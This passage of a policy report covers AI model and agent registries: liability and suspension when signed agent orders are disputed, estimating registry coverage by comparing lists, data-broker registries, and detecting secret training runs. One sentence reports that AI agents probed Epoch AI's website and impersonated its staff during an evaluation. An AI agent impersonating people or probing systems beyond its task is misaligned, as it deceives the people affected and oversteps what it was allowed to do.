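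A valid signature should make A responsible unless A can show otherwise, because A has the evidence. A can produce its agent's logs, which should show whether the agent placed the orders, and the operator can check its own records for changes to the key. If A could escape responsibility by blaming B, any company with a misbehaving agent could say that somebody had copied its number. But A should not have to prove that B was the culprit, only that the orders did not come from A's agent and that A had looked after its key.

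To hold B responsible, A or the police would need evidence about B. Until they have it, the registry should add nothing to B's entry. Otherwise, companies could damage a rival just by accusing it.

#### How fast to suspend

With a valid signature, the operator has to decide within minutes or hours whether to suspend A's key. Suppose the fraud costs suppliers €2,000 an hour, and losing the use of its agent costs an honest company €500 an hour. If p is the chance that the key is being misused, suspension is worthwhile when

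p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 500

This is true whenever p is above 20%. Thirty signed orders that A denies having placed would easily put p above that threshold, but an anonymous complaint with no orders attached would not.

A workable timetable might be:

| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | If A asks, and proves that it is A, software suspends the key |
| Within 1 hour | If a supplier asks, staff check the signatures and call A's emergency contact; if A denies the orders or doesn't answer, they suspend the key |
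| Within 12 hours | A proves its identity again and registers a new key, unless the evidence points to its own agent |
| After 72 hours | Any remaining suspension ends unless a senior official renews it and gives reasons |
| Within 14 days | A sends its logs, and the supplier sends any further evidence |
| Within 28 days of the decision | Either side may appeal to a court |

The entry should remain visible throughout, with A's name and the word "disputed", and only the key should stop working. If the operator hid the whole entry, other victims would not know whom to call.

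If fraudulent orders arrive with a valid signature from the new key, theft of the old key alone can't explain them. Either A's agent is placing the orders or the thief still has access to A's computers. In both cases, the agent should stop until somebody finds the cause.

#### Who pays

| What had happened | Who pays for the fraudulent orders | Who pays for A's lost business |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepted unsigned orders | The supplier | Nobody, since A's key stayed active |
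| A's own agent placed them | A | A |
| A thief took A's key | A, up to the time it reported the theft | A |
| The registry let somebody replace A's key | The registry | The registry |
| The supplier invented the orders | Nobody, as there were none | The supplier |
| The supplier made an honest mistake | Nobody, if no fraud took place | The registry |

Whoever pays could still sue the thief. If A's liability ends when it reports a theft, A has a strong reason to report quickly, since every hour of delay could cost it €2,000.

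A supplier that reports fraud in good faith should not have to pay for A's losses if the report is wrong, because otherwise few suppliers would risk reporting. But a rival could then use false reports to shut down A's agent on its busiest day. The registry can reduce this risk by requiring every reporter to give its name and submit the signed orders, and by making anyone who knowingly files a false report pay for A's losses.

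Compensation for honest mistakes need not be expensive. If a registry had 10,000 deployed agents and wrongly suspended 20 keys a year for 12 hours each, at a cost to the companies of €500 an hour, their losses would total €120,000. An annual charge of €12 per agent would cover this.

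## Estimating how much is missing and finding it

A model missing from the registry has no entry for anyone to dispute, so the registry's operator may never hear of it. The operator also can't work out coverage from the number of entries alone, because a registry with 1,000 entries has 95% coverage if 1,053 things are in scope but only 10% if 10,000 are. The operator needs to estimate how many things should be registered, which it can do by comparing the registry with a list that somebody else has made.

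### Estimating from two lists

Suppose a registry holds 60 models. A research group that has never consulted the registry lists 50 models, and 40 of those are in the registry. The registry therefore includes 80% of the group's models. If it includes the same share of all models in scope, then 60 is 80% of the total, and the total is 75:

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark 60 fish, put them back, and later catch 50 fish. If 40 of the 50 have marks, the lake holds about 75 fish.

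The two lists together contain 70 different models. Ten of these are missing from the registry, and the operator can write to their developers at once. The estimate also implies that about five more models are on neither list. If the group's 50 models were a random draw, the total would probably be between 69 and 81, and coverage between 74% and 87%.

The method depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists describe the same population at the same time. A model released after one list closed would be missing from it for an innocent reason.
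- The operator matches the lists correctly. If it overlooked 8 of the 40 matches because the names differed, it would estimate 94 models and 64% coverage.
- Everything on both lists is in scope. If 5 of the 10 unregistered models turned out to be exempt, coverage would be 89% (40 out of 45).
- A model on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list.

The last assumption is usually wrong, because well-known models tend to be on every list. Suppose there are really 100 models in scope:

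| | In scope | In the registry | On the group's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known models | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Obscure models | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The operator would see the same 60, 50 and 40 as before and again estimate 75 models and 80% coverage, but actual coverage is 60%. The coverage estimate is too high because the well-known models make the overlap large.

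Estimating each group separately would correct this. The estimates would be 40 × 35 / 35 = 40 well-known models and 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 obscure ones. But the operator would have to decide which models count as obscure, and the estimate of 60 is based on only five matches, so chance alone could move it by 20 or more in either direction.

The estimate of coverage can also be too low. If the second list came from complaints about unregistered models, for example, it would overlap little with the registry. But most lists that researchers make favour well-known models, so it is safer to treat the estimate as an upper limit.

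### Data brokers in four American states

A data broker sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with. California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont require brokers to register. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), compared the states' lists.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) reports that 750 different data brokers had registered in at least one state. The researchers copied five registries, including one that California's attorney general used to run, and put the fields into a common format. Software matched brokers by business name, e-mail domain and web domain, and the researchers checked the resulting lists of missing brokers by hand.

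| State | Brokers in its registry | Brokers registered elsewhere or earlier, but missing here | Share of the 750 in its registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 | 61% |
| Vermont | 441, including expired entries | 309 | 59% |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 | 37% |
| Texas | 226 | 524 | 30% |

The last column doesn't measure coverage, because many of the missing brokers may have had no duty to register. A broker that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California. Another may have registered in Vermont in 2020 and since left the business. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's letter to California, *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), explains that the laws also differ. For example, Vermont's covers companies that fall under federal credit-reporting law, while the other three states exempt them. The groups' data also contained at least one mistake. EFF later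 clarified that one of the 309 brokers had registered in Vermont that January.

The same letter shows where else each of California's 291 missing brokers had registered. Only 22 were on Texas's list of current registrations and 28 on Oregon's. The 254 on neither list appeared only in Vermont's registry, which includes expired entries, or in California's old one, so many of them may no longer be brokers.

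This makes California's registry look much more complete. It included 204 of the 226 brokers in Texas's registry and 247 of the 275 in Oregon's, or 90% of each. The two-list method gives a total of about 509 brokers using Texas's list and 511 using Oregon's, which puts California's coverage at about 90%.

Even that is probably too high, because a company whose lawyers know about Texas's law is more likely to register in California too, and a broker that ignores every state's law is on no list. By 20 June, California's registry had grown to 522 registrations, more than either estimate, though the researchers may have counted some related companies as one broker.

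Texas did much worse. Its registry included only 44% of the brokers in California's, although most brokers operate nationally, according to The Record. Weaker penalties may be part of the reason. Texas fines an unregistered broker $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse told the state's attorney general. California fines $200 a day with no annual cap, or $73,000 for a full year. The gap may also reflect Texas's newer law and its removal of expired entries.

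California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has since fined at least three companies on the list of 291. S&P Global paid $62,600, according to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. CalPrivacy (2026) announced a fine of $52,400 for Cybba, an advertising company, in August, and it announced one of $36,400 for SalesIntel Research in September. At $200 a day, these fines correspond to 313, 262 and 182 days without an entry.

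The list may not have prompted these cases. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted in late 2024 that regulators were already checking other states' registries for unregistered brokers, and California had brought at least seven cases before the groups wrote to it. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) counted Cybba as the fourteenth broker penalised for failing to register. Fourteen is a small number compared with 291, but a missing name is only a reason to start an investigation, and each case requires one.

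### Independent lists of AI models and agents

The best independent list of large models comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. According to its *AI scaling*, the institute's database contained over 3,700 models in late November 2026. Its list of the largest models names 33 that the institute believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold, and mentions another 22 that probably took fewer but might not have.

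That list runs only to mid-2025. Developers announced about two models of this size a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If they had merely kept that pace, the total would have reached nearly 70 by December 2026.

Only two of the 33 models have estimates above New York's threshold of 10^26: Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a later model, at about 5 × 10^26. Several others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

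Projections of the number of models are too uncertain to use for measuring a registry's coverage. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. If the European Commission had been notified of 100 models by then, its coverage could be from 33% to 97%.

Epoch's estimates for individual models are uncertain too, because many developers don't publish their training computation. For some models, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An official relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model was over the threshold and that its developer had missed a required notification.

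Smaller models are more likely to be missing from Epoch's data. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them met Epoch's criteria for a notable model, such as wide use or many citations. A registry with a low compute threshold would need a source besides Epoch.

One such source is Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download. It is the natural place to look for modified versions of open models, and uploads have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). However, Epoch searched the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face to compile its own list, so an operator that used Hugging Face and Epoch as its two lists would find a misleadingly large overlap. Merging them into one list and comparing that with the registry would be better.

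Researchers compile the AI Agent Index from companies' public statements about prominent products. Website owners can find other agents in their own traffic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's evaluation. Those agents were part of a test, so an index of commercial products would probably have left them out.

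| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's database | Announced models, with estimates of their training computation | Models that nobody has announced |
| Hugging Face | Downloadable models and many modified versions | Models whose weights stay private |
| AI Agent Index | Prominent agents that companies describe publicly | Agents that companies or hobbyists build for themselves |
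| Cloud bills | Who rented how many chips | What the chips did, and developers' own data centres |
| Chip sales | How much computing power exists, and roughly who owns it | Which models anyone trained with it |
| Incident reports | Systems that caused harm somebody noticed | Systems that have not caused harm yet |
| Whistleblowers | In-house models and false entries | Anything that staff don't know or are afraid to report |
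| Web traffic | Agents that visit other people's websites | Agents that pass as people or stay on internal networks |

Chip sales show how much training is possible, which is far more than anyone does. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre, run by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At the 50% utilisation assumed earlier, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days, or more than 100 such runs a year. Epoch has also found that the leading developers probably don't hold most AI computing power, so chip sales are a poor basis for estimating how many frontier models exist.

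### Models that stay inside the company

A model that its developer trains and uses only in-house is missing from most of these sources. Epoch looks for announcements, leaderboard scores and downloads, and a secret model has none of them. It also has no outside customers to report an incident, and if the developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud bill.

The two-list method can't detect such models. Suppose 25 secret models existed in addition to the 75 in the first example, and neither list included any of them. The operator would still count 60, 50 and 40 and estimate 75 models. Actual coverage would be 60%, not the estimated 80%, and adding more public lists would not change the estimate.

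An inspector could look for a secret run by accounting for how a developer used its chips. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose its records show 500 million for answering customers, 250 million for experiments and 60 million for a registered training run. That leaves 66 million hours, enough for another run above 10^26 operations, since 10^26 operations take about 56 million. But 66 million is only 7.5% of the total, and chips that were idle or under repair could easily account for it.

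A developer could also record a secret run as an experiment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of computing power to test ways to train models, so one more large experiment would not look odd.

Outsiders can sometimes do part of this calculation. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they published documents that Epoch AI used to compare the companies' total spending on research computing with the cost of their final training runs. But such documents give company totals, which don't show how many unreleased models a company has.

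Employees are probably the best source, because a run of this size needs many people. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found whistleblower protections in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act. New York should add them, because its office could not use public lists to find a start-up that trains a frontier model in secret.

### A routine for auditing coverage

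The operator of a registry of deployed agents could audit its coverage once a year in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of 100 deployments from an independent list of, say, 5,000.
2. Match each one against the registry, by code where there is one and otherwise by name, owner and web address. Suppose this finds 70.
3. Ask the owners of the other 30 why there is no entry. Suppose 3 have one under another name, 12 are out of scope, 9 admit that they should have filed, and 6 don't reply.
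4. Correct the registry by adding the 9 missing entries and the 3 missing names, and investigate the 6 that didn't reply.
5. Publish the estimate, with its uncertainty and the source of the list.

In this example, 73 deployments had an entry when the audit began. Coverage was between 83% (73 out of 88), if all 6 silent owners had a duty to file, and 89% (73 out of 82), if none did. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 75% to 96%. An operator that skipped the third step would have reported 70%, which is below that range.

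The operator should not count the 9 new entries in its estimate. The owners filed them because their deployments were in the sample, and nobody has written to the owners of the other 4,900 deployments. Counting the new entries would raise the estimate to at least 93% without making the rest of the registry more complete.

The operator can also use the answers to decide what to do next. If most of the 9 had never heard of the duty, it should write to everyone on the independent list. If most had decided not to file, larger penalties or a gate would help more.

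Many missing registrants will file once somebody contacts them. CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision and Stipulated Final Order Cybba Inc* (2026) records that Cybba registered after the agency contacted it about the missed deadline, and still had to pay a fine. A fine is reasonable for a company that misses a well-known deadline, but in the first year of an AI registry it could discourage honest replies. The operator could waive the penalty for anyone who files within 30 days of the first letter and charge the full amount after that.

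Penalties should also cover errors in existing entries. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warns that California's $200 daily fine applies to brokers that give incorrect information as well as to those that don't register. The agency also invites consumers to report errors, which gives it another source of corrections between audits.

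The operator should periodically change the independent list and not announce its choice in advance. If developers knew that it always checked against Epoch's database, those in the database would make sure to register, and the audit would find almost complete coverage even if hardly anyone else had registered.

The operator should state which kinds of model or agent its published figure covers. An estimate from web traffic, for example, applies to agents that visit websites. The operator should also give separate figures for large and small registrants and, if it can, for open and private models. It may have no estimate for in-house models, and it should say so to keep readers from assuming that the main figure includes them.

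### Signs of trouble between audits

Operators can detect some problems from their own records, such as a lack of withdrawals. If half of all models go out of use within two years, about 29% should do so each year, so a registry of 200 models should record nearly 60 withdrawals a year. If it records none, developers are probably not reporting them. The registry may then seem complete because entries for retired models offset the missing entries for models in use.

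A lack of corrections is just as suspicious. If contact people stay in their jobs for three years on average, roughly 28 of every 100 contacts will change in a year. An operator that receives only two new names per 100 contacts should telephone the rest. A new registry may have few changes because its entries are recent, so the operator should compare entries of the same age.

A burst of filings at the deadline is normal, since most people wait until the last minute. But hurried registrants make more mistakes, and some will file a nearly blank form to get a registration number. The operator can check a separate sample of filings from the last week before the deadline and compare its error rate with that of earlier filings.

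Filings that keep arriving long after the deadline are more worrying. California's brokers had to register by 31 January 2025, yet the registry gained nearly 100 registrations between early April and 20 June. Many of those companies were presumably in scope all along, and others like them may not have filed yet.

The operator should also check whether reported figures cluster just below a threshold. If 12 developers report training computation between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and only 2 report between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26, some have probably chosen what to count, or stopped training early, to stay below New York's threshold of 10^26. Stopping early is lawful, so the operator should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.
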